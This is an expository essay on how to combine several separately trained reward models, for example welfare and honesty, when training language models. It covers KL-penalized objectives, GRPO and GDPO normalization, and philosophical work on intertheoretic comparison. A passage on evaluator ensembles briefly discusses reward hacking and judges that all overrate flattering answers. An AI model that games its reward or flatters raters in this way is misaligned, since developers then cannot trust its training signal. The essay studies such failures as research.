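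If a minimum rule assumes only that reward levels are comparable, readjusting $\beta$ is not enough in general to restore the policy after a common transformation of the rewards. With $\beta=1$ and equal starting probabilities, B becomes 2.2 times as likely as A, and A becomes 2.7 times as likely as C. Replacing the rewards with their logarithms reduces these ratios to 1.4 and 2. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.42 restores the first ratio but raises the second to 5.2. If the common transformation is affine, one new value of $\beta$ restores every ratio.

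### The product and its logarithm

A product and its logarithm rank responses identically, but under a KL penalty they lead to different policies. The product gives probabilities proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{\prod_i r_i/\beta}$, and its logarithm gives probabilities proportional to $\pi_0\prod_i r_i^{1/\beta}$. The table shows both policies for the three letters, with equal starting probabilities and $\beta=1$.

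| Training reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 40.0% | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| Product, honesty tripled | 23.1% | 76.9% | Below 0.1% |
| Logarithm of the product | 40.8% | 42.9% | 16.3% |
| Logarithm of the product, honesty tripled | 40.8% | 42.9% | 16.3% |

Tripling the honesty scores triples every product, so the developer would have to triple $\beta$ to keep the same policy. The same change only adds $\log 3$ to the logarithm of every product, and that constant cancels. Rescaling the reward models separately therefore doesn't change a policy trained on the logarithm.

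This is a practical reason to prefer the logarithm, but it doesn't show that the resulting policy is morally better. The product and its logarithm also treat gambles differently. An even chance of a product of 1 or 10 has a higher average than a sure product of 5, but a lower average logarithm. Both comparisons are meaningful on separate ratio scales, so the choice between the two rewards depends on how cautious the developer wants to be. A third option is the square root of the product, which Williams's method would use for two models. It would give C 14.6%.

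### Equal rankings can train at different speeds

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a reward model with a perfect ranking is always optimal for best-of-$n$ selection but can make reinforcement learning very slow. The speed depends on the reward variance, which measures how far apart the scores of the current policy's likely responses are. A model could rank every response correctly and still give the likely ones almost the same score, which makes the variance low. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the cube root of one over the initial variance.

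Razin and colleagues built a perfectly accurate reward with low variance by compressing the gaps between scores in the reward they treated as the truth. When they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, with all rewards put on the same overall scale, this reward raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate ones did. Across the rewards they tested, the gain after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Accuracy still mattered in longer runs, where training on an inaccurate reward stopped helping sooner and could start to do harm.

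An increasing transformation that preserves a rule's ranking can therefore change what training achieves in a limited time. Multiplying all rewards by $c$ multiplies their variance by $c^2$, and a logarithm compresses large gaps more than small ones. The variance also depends on the policy. If the starting policy writes letters that differ in kindness but hardly in honesty, the honesty score will have little effect on a sum early in training, whatever its weight.

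### One network for all prompts

The formula for the best penalized policy treats each prompt separately, but one network has to answer them all. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) shows that training changes the probability of each sampled response in proportion to $W(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$ and averages these changes over prompts. If the changes conflict, prompts with larger gaps in $W$ have more influence.

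Suppose an update raises the average sum by 1 point on the prompt about the sick relative and lowers it by 0.6 points on a question about tax. If both prompts are equally common, the update is an improvement. Now suppose the tax question had been clearer, so that annotators for both principles made fewer errors on it and all its gaps doubled. The drop becomes 1.2 points, and training would no longer make the update, even though the ranking of responses on each prompt is unchanged.

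Whitfill and Slocum prove the general result. Two reward functions rank all policies by average reward in the same way exactly when

$$r^{(1)}(x,y)=a\,r^{(2)}(x,y)+b(x),\qquad a>0.$$

The constant $b(x)$ can differ between prompts because every policy receives it once per prompt, but the multiplier $a$ must be the same for all prompts. So no method can always find the best available policy using only labels of which response is better on each prompt, because two developers could agree on every label and still disagree about which prompts matter more.

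Such conflicts occurred when Whitfill and Slocum trained a policy directly on preference labels. By the end of training, the loss had risen on 27 of 100 held-out examples. They also asked annotators to choose between pairs of models that differed on three prompts. Training on the amounts annotators would pay for each improvement favored the annotator's preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on simple choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on the amounts favored the preferred model 92% of the time.

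The logarithm of the product avoids this problem if the scores have a true zero on every prompt. A change of units on one prompt then adds a constant to that prompt's scores, which Whitfill and Slocum's condition allows. The raw product still has the problem, because halving both models' units on the tax question doubles their scores and quadruples the products.

The next table gives the result for each rule, calculated directly from the definitions rather than taken from published theorems. The last column covers training one network when the admissible changes can differ between prompts.

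| Rule and available information | Best of several responses | Higher average | Average minus KL penalty | Scales that vary by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, comparable units | Meaningful | Meaningful | Meaningful if $\beta$ changes with the unit | Not meaningful |
| Sum, fixed units and free zeros | Meaningful | Meaningful | Meaningful with the same $\beta$ | Meaningful |
| Minimum, comparable levels only | Meaningful | Not meaningful | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |
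| Minimum, full comparability | Meaningful | Meaningful | Meaningful if $\beta$ changes with the unit | Not meaningful |
| Product, separate ratio scales | Meaningful | Meaningful | Meaningful if $\beta$ changes with the units | Not meaningful |
| Logarithm of the product, separate ratio scales | Meaningful | Meaningful | Meaningful with the same $\beta$ | Meaningful |

### Standardizing the combined score

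Some training algorithms remove the scale of $W$ automatically. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used alternative to PPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt and replaces each score with

$$A_j=\frac{W_j-\text{mean}(W_1,\dots,W_G)}{\text{std}(W_1,\dots,W_G)}.$$

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, observe that shifting or rescaling the rewards on any one prompt doesn't change these standardized scores, called advantages. Scales can therefore vary by prompt without changing the advantages under the sum with comparable units, the minimum with full comparability or the product with separate ratio scales, and $\beta$ needs no readjustment.

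The drawback is that the advantages no longer reflect how large the score differences on a prompt are. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two pass-or-fail rewards and two responses. Total scores of 0 and 1 lead to the same advantages as 0 and 2, although passing both tests instead of neither is the larger improvement. For a developer hedging between principles, a prompt where the responses differ by a white lie could count for as much as one where they differ by a dangerous deception.

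Standardizing also changes the effective strength of the KL penalty. Vojnovic and Yun show that with large groups this strength is $\beta\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward under the current policy. As the policy settles on one response, $\sigma$ shrinks and the penalty weakens. Suppose A and B start equally likely, A's reward is 0.02 points higher, and $\beta=0.04$, the default in one popular library. The ordinary penalized objective gives A a probability of 62%. With groups of two, Vojnovic and Yun's formula for GRPO gives 98%, and it would give the same figure if A's reward were 20 points higher.

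Dr. GRPO and DeepSeek-V3.2 subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun show that this restores the reward term of ordinary training, so the size of the gaps between rewards matters again, and so do the units. Liu and colleagues tried this version on a task where a model had to call software tools correctly and in the right format. Correctness improved as much as with their own method, which standardizes each reward separately, but the model didn't learn the format.

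GRPO's standardization doesn't correct an imbalance between the reward models. Tripling the honesty scores before adding them to the others still puts B ahead of A, because GRPO standardizes only the total. Standardizing each model's scores before adding them is a different step with its own assumptions.

### Training on order alone

When GRPO uses groups of two responses, standardizing their rewards leaves only the sign of the difference, so a response is rewarded for beating another sample from the current policy. Training on the minimum therefore requires only that the reward models' levels be comparable. When the policy that always writes A is compared with the one that writes C or D with equal probability, each wins half the time, and taking logarithms of the rewards doesn't change that.

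This property does not hold for larger groups. In a group of A, B and C, taking logarithms raises A's advantage under the minimum from 0.09 to 0.28. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) reports that standardizing in larger groups moved the predicted end point of training by up to 0.19 when the reward included a bonus for diverse answers. Policies trained from a 9-billion-parameter model ended within 0.01 of the prediction.

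Amini and colleagues train a policy to imitate best-of-$n$ selection, using only the ranking of responses for any number of samples. They show that this is close to ordinary penalized training with $\log F(y)$ as the reward and $1/(n-1)$ as the penalty strength. In a test on writing positive movie reviews, their method produced half of the best trade-offs between quality and distance from the starting policy on each of two quality measures, while ordinary training with a KL penalty produced 4% on one and 33% on the other.

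The reward in this method is a response's rank among the starting policy's own responses, so its meaning depends on what that policy tends to write. Moving from the middle of the ranking to the top earns the same increase in reward for any starting policy, but it may improve a letter very little if nearly all of the policy's letters are honest and kind, or a great deal if most of them mislead the reader.

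## Can separately trained reward scores be made comparable?

Standardizing a combined score doesn't change the balance between the reward models. To do that, a developer has to rescale each model's scores before adding them. The developer can always give two sets of scores the same spread, but needs a further reason to treat equal spreads as equal amounts of value. That reason can be a convention about fairness between the models, or evidence about how people trade one principle against another.

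### Giving every model the same spread

Range normalization subtracts a model's lowest score and divides by the distance from its lowest score to its highest, so every model runs from 0 to 1. Variance normalization uses the mean and the standard deviation instead:

$$z_i(y)=\frac{r_i(y)-m_i}{s_i}$$

Here $m_i$ and $s_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of model $i$'s scores over some set of responses. Both methods remove each model's zero and unit, including the part of the unit that comes from noisy annotators, because noise that halves all the gaps between a model's scores also halves $s_i$.

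Letters A, B and C score 4, 3 and 1 on welfare and 2, 2.8 and 3.2 on honesty. The ranges are 3 and 1.2, so range normalization makes a point of honesty count for $3/1.2=2.5$ points of welfare. The standard deviations are 1.25 and 0.50, so dividing by them gives the same ratio. A has a higher sum than B only if a point of honesty counts for less than 1.25 points of welfare, so B wins under both methods.

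The methods agree here because both models put B two thirds of the way from the lowest score to the highest. They can disagree sharply when the scores are distributed differently. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, describe Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. Range normalization makes the lie as bad as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony, so she must tell the truth, even if her credence in the ban were only 0.000001%. Variance normalization reduces this effect because the absolutist theory sorts nearly all options into two groups far apart, so its standard deviation is large relative to its range, while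 the utilitarian theory puts most options near the middle.

### Does equal variance give each principle an equal say?

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge normalization methods by a "principle of equal say", which holds that theories with equal credence should have equal influence on decisions. They motivate it with total utilitarianism, which values total wellbeing, and average utilitarianism, which values average wellbeing. If we normalize the two so that they agree about worlds with one person, total utilitarianism dominates nearly every real decision about population size, even when credence in it is low. If we normalize them to agree about worlds with $10^{100}$ people, average utilitarianism dominates instead.

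One of their two formal arguments treats a theory's scores for $n$ options as the coordinates of a point in $n$-dimensional space. A theory that scores all options equally has no influence, and all such theories lie on one straight line. A theory's say is its distance from that line. For the welfare model, the nearest point on the line gives every letter the mean score of 2.67, and the distance is

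$$\sqrt{1.33^2+0.33^2+1.67^2}\approx 2.16.$$

For the honesty model, the distance is 0.86. This distance is always proportional to the standard deviation, so giving models equal say means giving their scores equal variance. Other measures of distance lead to other methods. Using only the largest difference in any coordinate leads to range normalization, and adding up the absolute differences leads to a method based on the average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favor ordinary Euclidean distance because it treats every direction alike, but they grant that it isn't obviously the right choice.

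Their other argument uses the idea of voting power. Suppose we know nothing about how credence is divided among the theories, and we add a tiny amount of credence to one of them. The chance that this changes the choice between two options is proportional to the gap between them on that theory's normalized scale. The gain from the change, measured on the same scale, equals that gap, so the expected gain is proportional to the squared gap. The average squared gap over all pairs is proportional to the variance, so equalizing voting power means equalizing variance. If only the chance of changing the decision matters, the argument supports equalizing the average absolute gap instead. Only variance normalization has support from both arguments.

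A critic can reply that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly, and that if honesty has little at stake in most conversations, an accurate scale should reflect that. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal say has any bearing on how they really compare. They separate that question from the more modest aims of stopping extreme theories from dominating and finding a workable scale for theories that can't be compared at all. A developer can justify equalizing the variance of two reward models by one of these modest aims, but doing so doesn't show how much honesty is worth.

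### A third response can reverse the choice

The mean and standard deviation depend on which responses the developer includes. The table standardizes each model's scores over A, B and one other letter, then adds them with equal weights.

| Third letter (welfare, honesty) | Welfare standard deviation | Honesty standard deviation | A's lead on welfare | B's lead on honesty | Higher total, A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
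| (0, 2.4) | 1.70 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 2.45 | B |
| C (1, 3.2) | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.60 | B |
| (3.5, 8) | 0.41 | 2.66 | 2.45 | 0.30 | A |

A and B are the same in every row. In the first row, the third letter is far below them on welfare, which makes a welfare gap of 1 point look small. In the last row, it is far above them on honesty, which makes an honesty gap of 0.8 points look small. That letter would itself win the comparison, but the reversal doesn't depend on this, because a deceitful letter with scores of (3.5, −3.2) would also put A ahead of B and would lose to both.

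Normalizing over the available responses gives up Arrow's independence condition, and that is how it avoids the impossibility results for separate interval scales.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a method "narrow" if it normalizes separately within each decision, and prove that all narrow methods can produce circular recommendations. When there are only two options, normalizing preserves only which one each theory prefers, so a narrow method becomes a vote weighted by credence. The majority-voting cycle among X, Y and Z can then occur again. If the three rankings in that example have credences of 40%, 30% and 30%, X beats Y by 70 to 30, Y beats Z by 70 to 30, and Z beats X by 60 to 40.

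Narrow methods also prevent a theory from giving one decision more weight than another. Whether to tell a lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian, but a narrow method gives both theories' scores the same total spread. If all the sampled letters for a prompt are almost equally honest, the method would scale up trivial differences in honesty until they counted as much as large differences in welfare.

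### Normalizing over a fixed collection

For these reasons, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer "broad" normalization, which equalizes the expected variance over all the decisions a person might face. They use the probabilities the person would assign to those decisions before seeing any evidence, so the scale doesn't shift as the person learns.

A developer could approximate this with a fixed collection of prompts and responses. For each reward model, they would compute the variance of the scores within each prompt, average it over the prompts, and divide all of that model's scores by the square root of the average. They would compute the variance within prompts because each prompt has its own arbitrary offset, which would otherwise inflate it. The divisors stay fixed during training, so the result is an ordinary weighted sum. It can't produce cycles, and adding a new letter doesn't affect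 the choice between A and B. Large differences in honesty on one prompt can also count for more than small differences on another.

The result now depends on the collection of prompts instead of the other options. If the collection consists of customer-service prompts, and the typical standard deviation within a prompt is 1.5 for welfare and 0.5 for honesty, then a point of honesty counts as much as 3 points of welfare, and B wins. If the developer adds prompts about illness and debt, and the typical standard deviation for honesty rises to 1.5 while the one for welfare stays the same, then a point of honesty counts as much as a point of welfare, and A wins. Both collections are reasonable, and the aim of giving welfare and honesty equal say doesn't determine which to use.

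Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that broad methods are much harder to apply, because one rarely knows where an option falls among all possible options, but they say they are describing the correct choice, not a procedure for finding it. A developer does need a procedure, and so has to decide which conversations belong in the collection and how often each kind should appear.

### GDPO: normalizing each reward during training

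In January 2026, Liu and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia introduced a narrow method for reinforcement learning called GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. Where GRPO standardizes only the total, GDPO standardizes each reward within the group before adding:

$$A_j=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{r_{i,j}-\text{mean}(r_{i,1},\dots,r_{i,G})}{\text{std}(r_{i,1},\dots,r_{i,G})}$$

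It then standardizes these sums over the whole training batch. This step treats all the rewards alike, so their relative influence comes from the standardization within each group.

The main argument for GDPO is that GRPO "collapses" different combinations of rewards into the same training signal. For example, if two responses have total scores of (0, 1) or (0, 2), GRPO gives them advantages of (−0.71, 0.71) in both cases. GDPO gives the same advantages for (0, 1) but (−1.41, 1.41) for (0, 2), because the better response scores higher on both rewards.

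The argument is weaker when the rewards conflict. Liu and colleagues describe three responses that each pass one of two tests, with rewards of (1, 1, 0) on one test and (0, 0, 1) on the other. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero because their totals are equal. GDPO does the same when the tests have equal weights, because the two sets of standardized rewards are exact opposites and cancel when added. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' statement that GDPO would give nonzero advantages here.

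The same cancellation happens in a group that contains only A and B. A gets +0.71 for welfare and −0.71 for honesty, and B gets the reverse, no matter how far A leads on welfare or B leads on honesty. If the weights differ at all, the one that leads on the more heavily weighted principle gets the higher total.

In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extend the collapse argument to continuous rewards. They train models to describe images, with rewards for correctness, coverage and good writing. They prove that if the rewards are added first, the training signal for a response depends only on its total, given the other responses in the group, so responses with the same total but different strengths get the same signal. This is a defect only if the total is a poor measure of quality. If the rewards have a meaningful common unit, two responses with the same total are equally good and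 should get the same signal.

### How GDPO performed

Liu and colleagues compared the two algorithms on three tasks. In the first, small Qwen2.5 models learned to call software tools, with one reward for the correct call and another for the correct format. Over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and its average rate of correct formatting was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. GDPO's advantage was smaller for the 3-billion-parameter model, at 1.7 percentage points for accuracy and 0.6 for formatting.

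In the second task, models solved math problems and received a separate reward for keeping the response within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The table shows results on problems from the AIME 2024 competition.

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Correct answers | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Responses over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
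| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Correct answers | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Responses over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

GDPO made the answers much shorter and lost less accuracy than GRPO, though GRPO was slightly more accurate on some of the easier mathematical tests. In the third task, which added a reward for code that runs without errors, the algorithms passed similar shares of the tests, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers.

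*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* uses GDPO and a plain sum under GRPO as baselines for a different method on science questions. GDPO scored higher overall than the plain sum with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B (45.0 against 41.4), almost the same with Qwen2.5-1.5B (63.3 against 63.2), and slightly lower with Qwen2.5-3B (68.0 against 68.7). The paper calls GDPO a form of "implicit reward weighting".

GDPO's explicit weights did not reliably set priorities. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5, the share of overlong answers barely changed. It changed clearly only at 0.25. They explain this by saying that a model learns the easier goal first, whatever its weight. Standardization may add to the problem. In a group of 16 responses, the difference between passing and failing is 2 standard deviations when half meet the length limit, and 4.1 when 15 do. Standardization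 therefore widens the gap between passing and failing on a goal that the policy has nearly mastered, just when the developer might want to move on to another.

Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With this change, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. In the moral case, the equivalent would be to count a letter's effect on welfare only if the letter is honest enough. That is a strong ethical position, and it requires a meaningful threshold for honesty.

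### The objection that GDPO changes the weights

*Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Alibaba on an agent that carries out tasks on mobile phones, rejects separate normalization. It argues that dividing each reward by its own standard deviation changes the reward's effective weight and can change how responses rank under the original total. This happens with the letters, where A beats B under the plain sum but B beats A after each reward is standardized separately over A, B and C.

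The Alibaba team had a related problem with ordinary GRPO. Their agent earns 1 point for completing a task, minus a small penalty for wasted effort. When every attempt in a group succeeds, only the penalties differ, and standardization stretches those differences to full size. The weight on the penalty cancels out, so a weight of 0.1 has nearly the same effect as a weight of 1.

Their solution keeps the original total but sets a minimum for its divisor. If $p$ is the success rate above which the penalty applies, the minimum is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the standard deviation of success at that rate. When $p=0.8$, the minimum is 0.4. If the penalties make the totals vary with a standard deviation of 0.02, ordinary standardization raises this to 1, while the new method raises it to 0.05. All parts of the reward share the same divisor, so their relative weights stay the same.

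Whether the objection holds depends on what the original weights meant. The Alibaba team had decided that success was worth more than efficiency, so preserving their total preserved that decision. But the units of preference-trained welfare and honesty models depend partly on how careful their annotators were. Changing the ranking of A and B is then not clearly an error, because there was no better reason to trust the original ranking. That doesn't justify GDPO's ranking, which depends on what else the policy happened to write.

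### Ranks and volumes

Another group of methods discards the units. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) combine the goals of several people, each with their own reward function. They reject the sum because doubling one person's rewards can change the best policy, even though no one could detect the doubling from that person's behavior. They propose scoring a policy by the share of all possible policies it beats, measured as a volume in the space of policies. Changing the zero or unit of a reward function doesn't affect this share.

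In the three-letter example, always writing B beats two thirds of all policies on welfare and two thirds on honesty. Always writing A beats all the others on welfare and none on honesty. Adding these shares is a version of the Borda count, and B wins by 1.33 to 1. Alamdari and colleagues also adapt rules that aim for a policy high in everyone's ranking, and in their experiments these rules did especially well on fairness. But the shares depend on how one describes the options, so adding a dozen near-copies of C would change them.

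The philosopher Christian Tarsney objects that the Borda count implicitly assumes cardinal values, since it treats every step in a ranking as equally large. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* makes the same objection and gives an example in which the options are to give $5,000 to a malaria charity, to give $4,999, or to bomb a school. Points based on rank would make the gap between the two donations as large as the gap between the smaller donation and the bombing.

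Roberts offers a partial defence of the Borda count. If we know only a ranking, any step in welfare between adjacent options is as likely as any other to be the larger one, so our best estimate is that the steps are equal. On this view, the Borda count maximizes expected total welfare when we know little more than the rankings. A developer with reward models knows more, because the gaps between scores carry some information about the size of the steps.

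### What overall preferences can reveal

Instead of adopting a convention, a developer can ask annotators which response is better overall. The useful pairs are those where the principles conflict. Let $d_w$ and $d_h$ be one response's leads over another on welfare and honesty, and suppose that annotators prefer it with probability $p$, where

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=k_w\,d_w+k_h\,d_h.$$

The developer knows the leads from the existing reward models and wants to learn $k_w$ and $k_h$. A leads B by 1 on welfare and trails by 0.8 on honesty. B leads C by 2 and trails by 0.4. If 55% of annotators prefer A to B and 83% prefer B to C, then

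$$k_w-0.8\,k_h=0.2,\qquad 2k_w-0.4\,k_h=1.6,$$

so both values are 1. If the shares are 35% and 77% instead, $k_w$ is still about 1 but $k_h$ is about 2, and a point of honesty is worth two points of welfare. The developer can find this ratio even more directly from a pair that splits the annotators evenly. If that pair is A and B, the ratio is exactly $1/0.8=1.25$.

Two pairs are enough here only because their leads aren't proportional. A real dataset would need many pairs to average out noise and to check that the same exchange rate applies on different prompts.

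No amount of this data can make the levels comparable, because adding 10 to every honesty score changes neither $d_h$ nor any predicted preference. Overall preferences can therefore supply the missing comparison for a sum, but not for a minimum.

This conclusion assumes that annotators trade gains on one principle against losses on another at a fixed rate. If they instead judged each response by the principle it serves worst, their choices would depend on score levels as well as differences, and a developer could estimate the offset that best predicts those choices. The developer can test the assumption by finding pairs of responses with the same score differences but different levels, such as two very honest letters and two misleading ones. If annotators trade honesty for welfare differently in the two pairs, no weighted sum will fit their choices.

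### Fitting several reward models together

*ReWorld* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a joint loss of this kind for a model that generates videos of robots. Its reward model has four outputs, which score realistic physics, plausible robot movement, task completion and visual quality. Peng, Zhang and colleagues note that without a common constraint, one output might range from 0.1 to 0.2 and another from 1 to 5, so the second would dominate the sum.

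They therefore train each output with an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and apply the same loss to the weighted sum of all four, which pushes the outputs toward scales that predict overall preferences. On 300 videos rated by five experts, the full model's accuracy was 85.3%. It fell to 75.1% without the loss on the sum and to 65.4% with only that loss.

The improvement shows that joint training helps predict preferences, but it is weak evidence that the exchange rates are right. Peng and colleagues chose training pairs that differ a lot in one respect and as little as possible in the others, which helps each output specialize but leaves few trade-offs in the data. The training labels came from GPT-4o, which rated each video from 1 to 6 in all four respects. Any exchange rate between physics and visual quality therefore depends on how GPT-4o uses those rating scales and on the weights in the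 sum.

### Calibration to a shared target

Calibration converts a model's scores into estimates of an external target. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (August 2026) does this for several AI judges of the same responses. According to the paper, converting scores to ranks doesn't justify adding them. If the judges' raw scores lack a meaningful interval scale, each judge needs a conversion learned from the same target. The paper suggests isotonic calibration, which finds the increasing function of the score that best predicts the target on held-out examples.

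Suppose two judges both estimate factual accuracy, and experts have checked a sample of answers. If the answers one judge scores 7 and the answers the other scores 0.4 are both correct 80% of the time, calibration converts both scores to 0.8.

A welfare model and an honesty model have no such common quantity, so the developer might choose overall quality as the target. But calibrating each model to it separately can cause serious errors. Suppose people's overall ratings equal the sum of the welfare and honesty scores, which is 6 for A, 5.8 for B and 4.2 for C. As honesty rises from 2 to 2.8 to 3.2, the overall rating falls from 6 to 5.8 to 4.2. The best-fitting function that never decreases is flat, at 5.33, so the calibrated honesty model gives every letter the same score. Honesty then has no influence, although the raters gave it as much weight as welfare. This happens because the more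 honest letters in the sample are less kind. Fitting both models together, as with overall preferences, avoids this error.

Calibration over a whole dataset also doesn't remove the prompt offsets. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* writes each judge's calibrated score as the sum of the true quality, an offset for that judge and prompt, and an error that varies between responses. As before, the offsets cancel in an average but not in a minimum.

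The paper also proves that the scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates flattering answers by one point, the scores are the same as if flattery made answers one point better. The developer therefore needs an outside anchor to tell these cases apart. If the anchor has its own errors, they look like a mistake that all the judges share. The paper's remedy is to use two anchors with unrelated errors, such as an exact automatic check and a separate judge. But moral quality has no exact check, and two groups of annotators from the same culture may well share their errors.

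### Anchoring on cases where the principles agree

Philosophers have proposed a different kind of anchor. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* describes Jacob Ross's method, which is to find two options whose difference in value isn't in dispute between the theories and use that difference as the common unit. Tarsney has defended a related method for theories that agree about one source of value, such as pleasure, even though one of them also counts something else as valuable.

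For the letters, the developer might look for an edit that both principles support equally strongly, such as correcting a false statement about the relative's medicine. If the correction adds 2 points of welfare and 1 point of honesty, the developer would double the honesty scores to make the two gains equal, and B would win. But another edit might add 1.5 points to both, which requires no rescaling and leaves A ahead. Someone has to decide which edit the principles really support equally. That choice can reverse the result, as it did when total and average utilitarianism were compared by assuming they agree about one-person worlds and then by assuming they agree about enormous ones.

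Some pairs of theories may have no case that could be used to put them on a common scale. If one theory values only happiness and another values only the cultivation of virtue, neither provides a way to convert between the two.

Roberts describes how economists use income as an anchor, by asking what income would make a person in some standard situation as well off as they are now. The answers are all in pounds or dollars, so they can be added or compared. But treating equal incomes as equal wellbeing is a conjecture that people's own preferences don't establish. A developer would face the same question if they used the payments that Whitfill and Slocum collected from annotators to compare principles.

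To make levels comparable, annotators have to compare responses across criteria. Under the minimum rule, the choice between A and B depends on whether A's honesty is at a lower level than B's welfare. A developer could ask annotators whether A, the warmer letter, falls further short on honesty than B does on kindness. If it does, B has the higher minimum. One answer decides this pair, and enough such answers would locate the honesty offset for the prompt. But the next prompt has its own offset, so the developer would have to ask again or assume that a network can learn to predict the answers.

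### Whose judgement sets the exchange rate?

Each method takes the missing comparison from somewhere.

| Method | What it makes comparable | Who or what sets the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal variance within a group | Units, separately for each group | The responses that the policy happens to write |
| Equal variance over a fixed collection | Units | The developer who chooses the collection |
| Ranks or volumes | Positions among the options | The developer who decides what counts as a separate option |
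| Overall preferences | Units | Annotators who weigh the principles against each other |
| Cases of agreement | Units | The person who picks the case |
| Questions across principles | Levels | Annotators who compare shortfalls |

Normalization methods produce an exchange rate, even though they look neutral because nobody has to state an ethical view. Annotators at least judge the right subject. But for a developer who is hedging, weights fitted to annotators' overall preferences have the same problem as tuned weights, because they mix the annotators' credences with the value of a point.

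Suppose annotators have 75% credence in the welfare principle and 25% in the honesty principle, and their choices imply that a point of honesty counts as much as a point of welfare. Since their credence in honesty is a third as high, a point of honesty must represent three times as much value if the honesty principle is right. A developer with equal credences should therefore weight honesty three times as heavily as welfare, which favors B. The fitted ratio of 1 would favor A because it includes the annotators' credences. Multiplying the fitted weights by the developer's own credences would not remove the annotators' credences. To do that, the developer would have to ask annotators for their credences as well, and trust that their choices follow from those credences.

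Having a language model supply the overall preferences doesn't remove the problem, because the model's training has already set some balance between kindness and honesty, which the new policy will inherit.

### Accepting only verdicts that survive the uncertainty

A developer may be unable to settle on one exchange rate but still be confident that it lies within certain limits. Roberts recalls an example from Sen, who thought we could easily accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. Any remotely plausible comparison of their utilities would give that answer, so we don't need an exact one.

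Sen's theory of partial comparability makes this precise. It allows each person's utility to have its own multiplier, but requires the ratio of any two multipliers to be at least some number $b$ between 0 and 1. Units are fully comparable at $b=1$, and as $b$ approaches 0, only separate interval scales remain. One option ranks above another only if it has the higher sum for every permitted set of multipliers.

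Let $k$ be the honesty multiplier divided by the welfare multiplier, so $k$ lies between $b$ and $1/b$. With equal weights, the letters compare as follows.

| Comparison | Lead in the sum | Holds while $k$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | $1-0.8k$ | 1.25 |
| A over C | $3-1.2k$ | 2.5 |
| B over C | $2-0.4k$ | 5 |

If the developer is sure that neither unit is worth more than 1.1 times the other, A beats both other letters. If the units may differ by up to a factor of two in either direction, so that $k$ lies between 0.5 and 2, A and B both still beat C, but neither beats the other. With no limits on $k$, one letter ranks above another only when no model scores it lower and at least one scores it higher.

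Credences can settle a comparison even when the exact exchange rate, $k$, is unknown. With 70% credence in welfare and 30% in honesty, A's lead over B is $0.7-0.24k$, which is positive while $k$ is below about 2.9. A therefore beats B throughout the range from 0.5 to 2.

A developer also needs evidence for the limits on $k$, and could get it by estimating $k$ from the overall preferences of several groups of annotators and using the lowest and highest estimates. If the estimates run from 0.7 to 1.1, A has the higher equal-weight sum at every estimate. If one group's estimate is 1.6, the choice between A and B depends on that group's estimate, so the developer knows where to look for more evidence. Limits based only on differences in annotator noise would be too narrow, because they leave out disagreement about how much honesty matters.

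Roberts also considers a less cautious approach, which assigns probabilities to the possible multipliers and compares expected sums. This gives a complete ranking, but the result can depend on which unit stays fixed. Suppose $k$ is equally likely to be 0.4 or 2.5, so its average is 1.45. A's expected lead in welfare points is $1-0.8\times1.45=-0.16$, so B wins. In honesty points, a point of welfare is worth $1/k$, which is also equally likely to be 2.5 or 0.4. A's expected lead is then $1.45-0.8=0.65$, so A wins. Averaging therefore requires first choosing a common unit, which the developer lacked. Roberts's intermediate proposal ranks two options only when the probability is predominantly on one side. This avoids the problem because changing the unit doesn't change the sign of A's lead for either value of $k$.

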